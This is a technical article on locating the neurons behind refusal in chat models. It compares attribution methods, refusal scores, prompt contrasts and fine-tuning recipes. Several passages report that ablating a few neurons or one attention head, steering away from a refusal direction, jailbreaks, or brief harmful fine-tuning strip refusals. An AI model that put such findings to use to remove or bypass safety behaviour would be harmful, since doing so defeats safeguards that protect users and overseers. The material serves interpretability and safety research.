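# Finding the neurons behind refusal in language models: attribution methods and the effect of the fine-tuning recipe

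## What safety neurons are and how refusal is trained into a model

Safety neurons are neurons inside a language model whose activity helps produce safe behaviour, most visibly the refusal of harmful requests. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. If a chat model answers a request for burglary instructions with "I cannot fulfill your request", someone with access to its weights may want to know which neurons produce that answer. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, counted 350,208 neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba.

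Testing neurons one at a time is slow, and testing every combination is infeasible. Researchers therefore use attribution methods to score each neuron's estimated contribution to refusal, then intervene on the highest-scoring neurons to see whether refusal changes. Different methods can produce different lists of neurons, and how the model was trained to refuse may be part of the reason.

### What a neuron adds

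A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer then updates it twice, once with an attention step and once with a feed-forward (MLP) step:

$$\tilde h = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde h + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)$$

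The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step uses it. Each component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added. Scoring neurons depends on being able to divide this sum into shares. The shares never fully separate the neurons' effects, because later components use what earlier ones added, and a neuron can therefore affect the output through them.

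The attention step consists of several heads. Each head gathers information from the current and earlier token positions and adds a transformed version of it at the current one. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) conclude in *From Detection to Refusal* that a neuron cannot pick out the harmful word in a prompt by itself, because it cannot compare tokens. It can only transform or strengthen a signal that attention has already brought to its position. In the circuit they describe, some heads detect harmful content, neurons pass on and amplify that signal, and other heads turn it into a refusal, so studying only the neurons covers just the middle of the process.

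Most current open models use a gated feed-forward layer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector after normalisation, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. For neuron $j$, the gate matrix gives one number and the up matrix gives another. Their product, after $\sigma$ has acted on the first, is the neuron's activation $a_j$. The down matrix holds a fixed vector $v_j$ for the same neuron, and the whole layer is then just

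$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j$$

A neuron adds its activation times its output vector to the residual stream. The activation changes with the prompt and position, but the output vector is fixed after training, so the neuron can only push the residual stream along one line, in either direction and with varying strength. Whether it matters for refusal depends on how its activation responds to a harmful request and whether its output vector points in a direction that affects the answer. The scoring methods differ largely in how they measure or combine these two factors.

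### Why the first answer token counts for so much

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix and gets one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. These openings also affect the rest of the answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has been pretrained but not safety-trained, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize,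 but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. A model that has begun to refuse usually continues to refuse, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text.

The same group compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Along harmful answers, the two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. This makes the neurons behind refusal easier to find, because comparing logits at a single position captures most of the decision to refuse or comply. Liu and colleagues tested this in three model families and found that whether refusal openings scored higher than compliance openings at the first position predicted the answer that followed on 94–100% of harmful prompts.

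Training mainly affects the opening of a refusal, even though the example refusals run to many tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on gradients in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts its next tokens with high confidence. The gradient of a softmax probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one, so most of the update comes from the first few tokens. Their theorem assumes that the later tokens have probabilities close to one. In the two Llama models they measured, the next-token probability rose steeply after the opening but levelled off well below one, so the argument describes only a tendency.

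The effect of safety training is not always shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on data in a staged order raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20–100 from 3.3 under standard preference training to 9.0. In models that reason at length before they answer, much of the decision to refuse may be made before the answer starts, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measures the reasoning trace as well as the end of the prompt. Measuring at the first answer token works well for ordinary chat models but may not suit others.

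### What each kind of training rewards

Liu and colleagues report that a base model already leans weakly towards refusal, by about 4 logits, compared with about 16 after fine-tuning. They attribute the early lean to pretraining data that developers had filtered for safety. The fine-tuning recipe, the sequence of training stages after pretraining, turns this lean into regular behaviour. The common stages reward rather different things.

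**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers. For each token in the example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss has no term for answers to avoid, so training can make those answers more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the preferred answers in a preference dataset, and the probability of the rejected answers also rose.

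**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** usually begins with SFT. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective as the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model, a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from the SFT model. Because the training is online, the model learns only from answers that it currently produces. Qi and colleagues see this as a cause of shallowness, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening and so gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

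**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** drops the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. For one pair, the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model, and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function. The objective rewards a margin: the preferred answer must gain on the rejected one, relative to the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round weigh most in the update. Only the difference counts, so training can lower the loss by making compliance less likely as well as by making refusal more likely.

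**Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** trains a model in one stage to reproduce preferred answers and keep rejected ones comparatively unlikely, without using a reference copy. Hong and colleagues add a weighted penalty to the ordinary SFT loss. The penalty is $-\log\sigma\big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The odds of an answer are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is its probability averaged over tokens.

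**SFT on reasoning chains** uses the same imitation loss on different examples. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), the examples contain a written argument about whether the request is safe, followed by the decision. The model is trained to reproduce both the argument and the decision, still without using rejected answers.

**Distillation** trains a smaller model (the student) to match the output of a larger one (the teacher). The student can pick up the teacher's refusals without any human ranking the student's answers. Gemma-2-9B was trained this way. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is why its internal refusal signals looked more alike across different kinds of later training than those of the other two models they studied, but they did not test this.

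Real recipes apply these methods in sequence. Chen and colleagues, for instance, applied SFT on general conversations and then DPO on harmlessness data. Readers can therefore learn little from a label such as "an RLHF model" about the data or the order and strength of the training stages, any of which could affect where refusal ends up in the network.

### From one direction to many, and to neurons

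The modern study of refusal inside chat models took shape around *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues recorded the residual stream on harmful and on harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector called the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the stream stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. The 13 included models aligned by plain fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi) and models aligned by preference optimisation (Llama and Gemma), so the existence of such a direction does not seem to depend on the fine-tuning recipe. The experiment did not address which neurons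 contribute to the direction.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they report finding multidimensional cones in which every direction controls refusal. They also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other after passing through later layers. They still found several separate directions when they applied a stricter test, which requires that intervening on one direction not affect the other.

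Zhao and colleagues, in 2025 work summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction at the template tokens after it. A jailbreak, a prompt built to get round refusal, can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction stays active. A neuron that responds to harmful content therefore does not necessarily produce the refusal.

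Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extended the study of refusal to 11 categories of non-compliance, including unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet pushing the model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused. Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect, as safety refusals collapsed while the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the unsupported or unclear requests.

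The single direction was a good first approximation, but it left out a lot of structure. Researchers still routinely use it as a measurement tool, for example in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026).

A direction describes the state of the residual stream but doesn't identify which components produced it. The first safety-neuron study, by Chen and colleagues, compared models before and after preference training and recovered over 90% of the safety gain by intervening on about 5% of the neurons, or some 20,000. In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues cut the lead of refusal openings over compliance openings by 64% using only 50 neurons. Chen and colleagues scored the safety of whole answers, while Liu and colleagues measured logits at one position. This difference may help explain the gap in neuron counts, since keeping an entire answer safe may well take more neurons than choosing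 its first word.

### Why the location matters

A list of neurons that cause refusal would be useful first of all for auditing, because a model can score well on refusal benchmarks through a mechanism that a small disturbance would break. When Liu and colleagues switched off their 50 neurons, the form of the response changed on 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but only three answers contained harmful help. Most of the rest replaced the stock refusal with a warning about harm. In that model, the stock refusal was fragile, but the underlying tendency to avoid giving harmful help was more robust. A benchmark that counts refusal phrases could not have distinguished the two.

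Once the attention heads and neurons that affect safety have been identified, they can also be strengthened. Chu and colleagues did this in six models without further training. The share of safe responses under an automated jailbreak attack rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, though nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded. Average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by only 1.7%.

The remaining use is protecting refusal during later training, which can easily remove it. Qi and colleagues saw the rate of harmful answers rise from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps on harmful examples, with the largest changes at the first few answer tokens. A training objective that held the probabilities of those tokens near their original values reduced the damage. That objective acts on the model's output, while knowing which neurons produce refusal would let a developer monitor them directly as customers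 or colleagues fine-tune the model further.

All of this assumes that the list of neurons is correct. Liu and colleagues found that their own method beat gradient-based scoring on Qwen3-4B but lost to it on Llama models, and they attributed the difference to model family and fine-tuning recipe. But Qwen and Llama also differ in other ways, including architecture and pretraining data. Nguyen and colleagues compared the effects of training more directly, because they started from the same base models and varied the training objective. Does the best method for finding refusal neurons depend on how developers trained the model, or on some other difference between the models tested so far?

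## Setting up the measurement: the refusal score, the prompt pairs and the unit

Two attribution methods can give different results for the same model because they calculate importance differently, or because the people running them measured different things. Before running a method, researchers have to choose which number represents refusal, which prompts to compare and what kind of component to score. These choices can change the result a great deal. When Liu and colleagues swapped one refusal token for another, 70% of the selected neurons changed.

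### The logit gap

Liu and colleagues measure refusal with the logit gap. They pick a small set $\mathcal R$ of tokens that open refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", and a small set $\mathcal A$ of tokens that open compliant answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". For a prompt $X$, the score is

$$F(X)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal R} z_t(X)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal A} z_t(X)$$

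where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ at the first answer position. A positive $F$ predicts refusal and a negative one compliance.

Softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from each, so $F$ is also a difference between two average log-probabilities. A gap of 4, roughly what the base model had, makes a typical refusal opening about 55 times as likely as a typical compliance opening. A gap of 16, roughly the figure after fine-tuning, makes it about nine million times as likely. Halving that second gap would hardly change the probability of refusing, which is already close to one, so partial effects like this are visible in logits but mostly hidden in probabilities.

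Each logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix. An average of dot products equals the dot product with the average, so the whole score comes down to one direction:

$$F = d_F\cdot \mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(L)}\big),\qquad d_F=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal R}u_t-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal A}u_t$$

Here $h^{(L)}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and the formula has an added constant if the unembedding has a bias. The direction $d_F$ depends only on the weights and the two token sets, so computing it requires no prompts, whereas the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is computed from averaged activations. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can use $d_F$ to divide the score among the components that wrote to the stream. Perturbation-based scores are based on this division.

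Liu and colleagues write the formula without the final normalisation. In most current open models, that step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$, which gives

$$F=\frac{(g\odot d_F)\cdot h^{(L)}}{\mathrm{rms}\big(h^{(L)}\big)}$$

We can fold the gain into the direction, but not the division by the vector's size, because that size depends on everything in the stream. The score is therefore linear in the normalised vector but only approximately linear in the raw one. Ablating a neuron whose output vector has no component along the direction can still shift $F$ a little, because it changes the size of the raw vector. Without a bias term, the division never changes the sign of $F$.

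A smaller choice is whether to average the logits or take the largest. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar margin with up to 40 opening phrases on each side. Its text defines the margin with maxima but its algorithm uses means, so anyone repeating such a study would need to check the code. A mean gives a token the model would never choose as much weight as the most likely one, while a maximum makes the score nonlinear because the token with the largest logit can differ from prompt to prompt.

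### How well the score tracks refusal

Liu and colleagues found that the sign of $F$ matched the generated answer on 94–100% of harmful prompts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chat models refuse most harmful prompts anyway. Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 prompts that the team used to find its refusal neurons, so always predicting refusal would have been right on 88% of them. Borderline prompts, which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, would be a harder test of the score.

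The sign is also less reliable after an intervention on the model. When the team ablated 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, 12 of the 14 refusals became answers that the team counted as compliance, but the average gap fell by only 49%, so it still indicated refusal. A likely explanation is that the ablated model often began by naming the activity and calling it illegal, and words like "Hacking" are in neither token set.

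*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing the probability of refusal tokens with that of all other tokens in the vocabulary. For each language, it takes the refusal tokens from the model's own output, choosing frequent first tokens that distinguish answers to harmful prompts from other answers. The score therefore includes openings that a short list of compliance tokens would miss, but it would count a warning that starts with "Hacking" as not refusing.

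The token sets can be too broad as well as too narrow. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that the token "I" is not specific to refusal, since a helpful answer can also begin with it. The paper therefore also measures the log-probability of a longer refusal prefix and of a complete refusal sentence. These measures are more specific to refusal, but each covers only one wording.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the token sets affect the list of top neurons:

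| Change to the token sets | Top-50 neurons kept |
|---|---|
| Compliance set cut from five tokens to two | 78–86% |
| Refusal set widened from one token to three | 54% |
| A different refusal token | 30% |

Two random sets of 50 neurons from Qwen3-4B would almost never share even one, so an overlap of 30% is far above chance. Liu and colleagues think the neurons should change with the token, since a different token defines a different direction and so a different circuit. That is reasonable for explaining one particular opening, but someone looking for the neurons behind refusal in general may find that much of the list concerns the choice between "I" and "Sorry". Repeating the analysis with several refusal tokens and keeping the neurons that recur would be a sensible precaution.

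Moving to a later token changes the list of neurons even more. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found a separate set of 50 neurons for each of the first four tokens of a refusal beginning "I can't provide". Any two sets shared only 1 to 5 neurons. With the first-token set ablated, the model complied with none of 16 prompts, but with the set for the third token ablated, which turns "I can" into "I can't", it complied with 14. With all four sets ablated together, it complied with only one, so the effects clearly do not simply add. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but the first token seems to be a poor place to look for this model's decision to refuse, even though the team used $F$ at the first token to compare attribution methods on it.

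### When the first token is the wrong place to look

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* points out that a reasoning model's refusal could be determined at the start of its chain of thought, at any point within it, or at its end. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that the chain reinforces refusal in one such model, so measuring activations at a single position gives an incomplete account. The same caution applies to the models that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned on reasoning chains that precede the safety decision.

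Some refusals don't begin with a stock phrase. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples that explained why a request was harmful but contained no statement of refusal. The model complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. It also answered 71% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 48% after training on refusal statements alone. Developers who want fewer needless refusals therefore have a reason to train this way, and a score based on "I" and "Sorry" could badly underestimate how often the resulting model refuses.

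The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can begin by agreeing and then reverse its position. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of score, with "No" and "Yes" as the token sets, to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. They ablated ten neurons in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked it to confirm that the capital of France was London. A first-token score would count its answer as agreement because it began by agreeing, even though it went on to explain that London was the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris that of France.

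Checking the full answers helps only if the check does not rely on the same refusal phrases. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that both their margin and the classifier that judges the model's answers respond to refusal openings, so a model that had learned only to sound like it was refusing could pass both. Their edits also raised refusal on 45 harm categories they had not used for selection, which makes that less likely. They consider the definitive test to be a judge that handles varied refusal wording.

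### Which prompts to compare

Much of the score on a single harmful prompt is unrelated to harm. A neuron that raises the logit of "I" at the start of every chat answer contributes equally to $F$ whether the user asks for a weapon or a recipe. Eswar and colleagues argue that attribution on one prompt therefore picks out components that process prompts in general, and that subtracting the result for a matched harmless prompt cancels what the two share.

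Their experiments give some indirect support. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse more by zeroing selected weights. When they chose the weights by average activity, with no contrast, refusal of hateful requests fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. When they used contrastive attribution, it rose above 80%. The activity baseline also left out the refusal margin, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to the contrast alone.

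Studies differ in how closely they match the harmful and harmless prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compared 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench with 450 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Lists like these are easy to get, but they differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and any of those differences can affect the result. Chu and colleagues instead changed a single word, asking how to make either a bomb or a model out of everyday items.

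Liu and colleagues mostly scrambled the harmful keyword, for example turning "methamphetamine" into "metahmphetamine". A person can still read the word, but the model receives different tokens. They also tried replacing the keyword with a blank and using a topic-matched prompt. Scrambling and topic matching shared 36 of their top 50 neurons, scrambling and keyword removal 32, and topic matching and keyword removal 31. When they split the prompts at random into two halves and used the same contrast on both, the two lists shared 47. The type of contrast therefore affected the list considerably more than the particular prompts did, although about 30 neurons stayed on the list when the contrast changed.

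The list of neurons also depends on the kind of harm in the prompts, so a prompt set made up mostly of one kind will give a list for that kind. Prompts about suicide gave a list that shared 66% of its neurons with the general one, but the top neuron on the general list was not in the top 500 for suicide. Eswar and colleagues found similar groupings among weights in Qwen3-8B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The index was 0.445 between hate and crime and 0.287 between medical and legal requests, but at most 0.13 between the hate and crime group and the medical and legal group.

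### Recognising harm is not the same as refusing

Even a perfectly matched pair is ambiguous, because the two prompts differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and compared their hidden states with those of correctly handled instructions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model handled it wrongly. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that follow the instruction, they grouped by whether the model refused. Removing those template tokens greatly reduced refusal of harmful instructions, which suggests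 that refusal is often formed there.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a causal test. After a harmless instruction, they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Without the added question, though, either push makes the model refuse harmless instructions.

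A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not refusing, since a true refusal would decline to answer the question. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by making the model produce refusal-like words. The second half of the test is therefore in some doubt, because "No" could reflect either an unchanged judgement or a push towards negative words. The first half is less open to this doubt, because there the intervention made the model say "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal word. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation between harmfulness and refusal with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together to make refusal harder for attacks to suppress.

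A harmful–harmless contrast can therefore find neurons that recognise harm. The refusal score filters out some of them, because a neuron must affect the refusal logits to rank highly. But a recognition neuron in an early layer can affect those logits through later layers, so a method that counts indirect effects may include it when a method that counts only direct effects would not. The two methods can therefore produce different lists without either being wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do, so large differences between the lists for different harms may suggest that the analysis has found recognition neurons.

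When the model makes enough mistakes, their four groups of instructions suggest a better contrast, between harmful prompts it refuses and harmful prompts it accepts. This keeps harmfulness roughly fixed while the behaviour changes. If the accepted prompts are jailbreaks, however, their unusual wording brings back the problem of unmatched pairs.

### What counts as one component

Attribution can score neurons, weight rows, attention heads or directions. Eswar and colleagues score weight rows. A weight row is the set of weights that produces one output number of a matrix, in either the attention or the feed-forward step. They call these rows neurons, which can be confusing, but zeroing some of these rows does have the same effect as ablating a neuron. If a neuron's row in the gate or up matrix is zeroed, one of the two factors in its activation becomes zero, at least with the nonlinearity these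 models normally use, so the neuron adds nothing.

A row of the down matrix instead produces one coordinate of the layer's output, so zeroing it removes that coordinate from every neuron's output vector in the layer. Of the rows that one attribution method ranked in the top 1%, 77.6% came from the gate and up matrices on Llama-3.1-8B and 69.4% on Qwen3-8B. Most of the selected rows therefore correspond to individual neurons, but a neuron can appear twice, through its gate row and its up row, so counts of rows and neurons are not directly comparable.

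A search restricted to neurons leaves out attention heads, which are much larger units and can matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on Llama-2 in which ablating a single head raised the success rate of attacks from 4% to 64%. The drawback of using a direction in the residual stream is that it doesn't single out any component.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether single neurons are worth studying. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a vision model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. If that is right, each neuron on a list of refusal neurons represents only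 part of refusal and also helps represent other concepts.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that reading of the evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron could therefore have a different job on each side and still count as clean, and ablating it would remove both jobs. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

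Two more technical studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output in another Qwen model. Most neurons had either a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, though some combined unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different prompts. One neuron they describe adds the token "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, so it seems to have two functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output.

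Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised their model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The strongest reply so far is a pseudonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total, and the biggest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Another forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), objected that such findings depend on the prompts studied. This is a real concern for refusal because jailbreaks are unusual prompts by design.

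Attribution requires each neuron to have a consistent effect on the refusal score, but not a single meaning. If a neuron has other functions, they show up as side effects when it is ablated. When Liu and colleagues ablated their 50 general safety neurons, 7 of 17 answers about suicide became firmer refusals, apparently because some of those neurons had been softening the wording. Neurons that are easy to interpret are also not necessarily the best safety tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

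## Gradient-based scores

Measuring each neuron's effect on the refusal score $F$ by direct intervention soon takes too much computation as models and prompts grow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treated a neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gave them 2.7 billion components to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradients provide an estimate with much less computation, because backpropagation, which developers also use to train models, computes the slope of $F$ with respect to every activation in one backward pass.

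### Four scores from one expansion

Take one neuron with activation $a$ on a harmful prompt, and write $F(a)$ for the refusal score as that activation varies and the later layers respond. Replacing $a$ with a reference value $r$, the baseline, changes the score by $F(r)-F(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates this change from the slope at $a$:

$$F(r)-F(a)\;\approx\;(r-a)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

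The **plain gradient** is the slope $\partial F/\partial a$ alone, without a baseline. A positive value means that a higher activation would raise the refusal score. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a neuron's activation, which can differ from how much the neuron contributes to the score. For example, a neuron with slope 3 and activation 0.01 adds roughly 0.03 to $F$, while one with slope 0.5 and activation 4 adds roughly 2, but the plain gradient ranks the first higher.

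The neuron adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is its output vector. Its slope is therefore $v\cdot\partial F/\partial h$, where $h$ is the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. This product includes the direct path to the output and every path through later heads and neurons, so gradient scores include indirect effects.

**Gradient times activation**, $a\,\partial F/\partial a$, uses zero as the baseline. The score estimates how far $F$ would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero, so a positive score means that the neuron supports refusal.

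**Attribution patching** takes its baseline from a second prompt. If $a'$ is the neuron's activation on the matched harmless prompt, the score is

$$(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

which estimates what activation patching would show. The sign now runs the other way, because the score predicts the change in $F$ and a neuron that supports refusal gets a negative value. Kramár and colleagues need two forward passes and one backward pass to score every neuron on a pair of prompts. The two baselines can give very different results. Consider a neuron with slope 0.5 whose activation is 3.0 on harmless prompts and 3.2 on harmful ones. Gradient times activation gives it 1.6, and attribution patching gives it −0.1.

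**Integrated gradients** (IG) replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path from the baseline. With $a$ and $r$ now standing for whole lists of values, the score of entry $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(a_j-r_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\big(r+\alpha(a-r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

A positive score again means support for refusal. The method is attractive because its scores add up to exactly $F(a)-F(r)$, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, $F$ changes along the path at a rate equal to the sum of the terms $(a_j-r_j)\,\partial F/\partial a_j$, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the slope over a few points on the path, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. Eswar and colleagues used 16 points, and Liu and colleagues used 20.

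Completeness is straightforward for a model's inputs because they do not depend on one another, but neurons do. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to extend integrated gradients to neurons. Conductance moves the input embeddings along the path and, at each step, multiplies the slope by the change in the neuron's activation during that step. IG-inputs follows the same path but multiplies the average slope by the neuron's total change, which is a good approximation only if the neuron changes at a steady rate. IG-activations holds the input fixed and changes the neuron's activation directly. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled, though recent benchmarks use the other two. Two papers' "integrated gradients" scores for neurons may therefore be different quantities.

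If IG-activations varies only one neuron, the integral equals the effect of patching that neuron, so the score is exact but takes no less computation than patching. The method saves computation only when it varies many neurons together. The scores then divide the combined effect among those neurons, so a neuron's score may differ from the effect of patching it alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ raises the refusal score up to a ceiling of 1, so that $F(a)=\min(a,1)$, and its current activation is 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers $F$ from 1 to 0, so the true effect of ablation is −1. But $F$ is flat at $a=2$, so the gradient is 0. Gradient times activation is therefore also 0, as is attribution patching for any baseline.

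Integrated gradients from 0 do better. The slope is 1 on the lower half of the path and 0 on the upper half, so the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1. This is the right size, and it is positive because the score measures the neuron's contribution, not the effect of removing it. Ten evenly spaced steps, at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2, give between 0.8 and 1, depending on how the software treats the kink at $a=1$.

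Now suppose the ceiling applies to the sum of two neurons' activations, so $F=\min(a_1+a_2,1)$, and both activations are 1. Ablating either neuron leaves $F$ at 1, and ablating both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give each neuron 0.5, a reasonable division of their joint effect. Someone who checked these scores by ablating one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that both were false positives.

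### What LRP changes in the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of $F$ at the output and passes it backwards, dividing it among the components of each layer so that the total stays the same. In a linear step, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) note in *RelP* that this basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input. Other versions of the rule damp noisy contributions or give more weight to positive ones.

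LRP therefore differs from ordinary backpropagation at the nonlinear steps, where it treats some of the quantities as constants. For example, the activation function SiLU is $x\,\sigma(x)$, and LRP holds the factor $\sigma(x)$ constant at its current value. Similarly, in the example above, we can write $\min(a,1)$ as $a$ times the ratio $\min(a,1)/a$, which is 0.5 at $a=2$. Holding that ratio constant gives a relevance of $2\times0.5=1$, the same result as integrated gradients but from a single backward pass.

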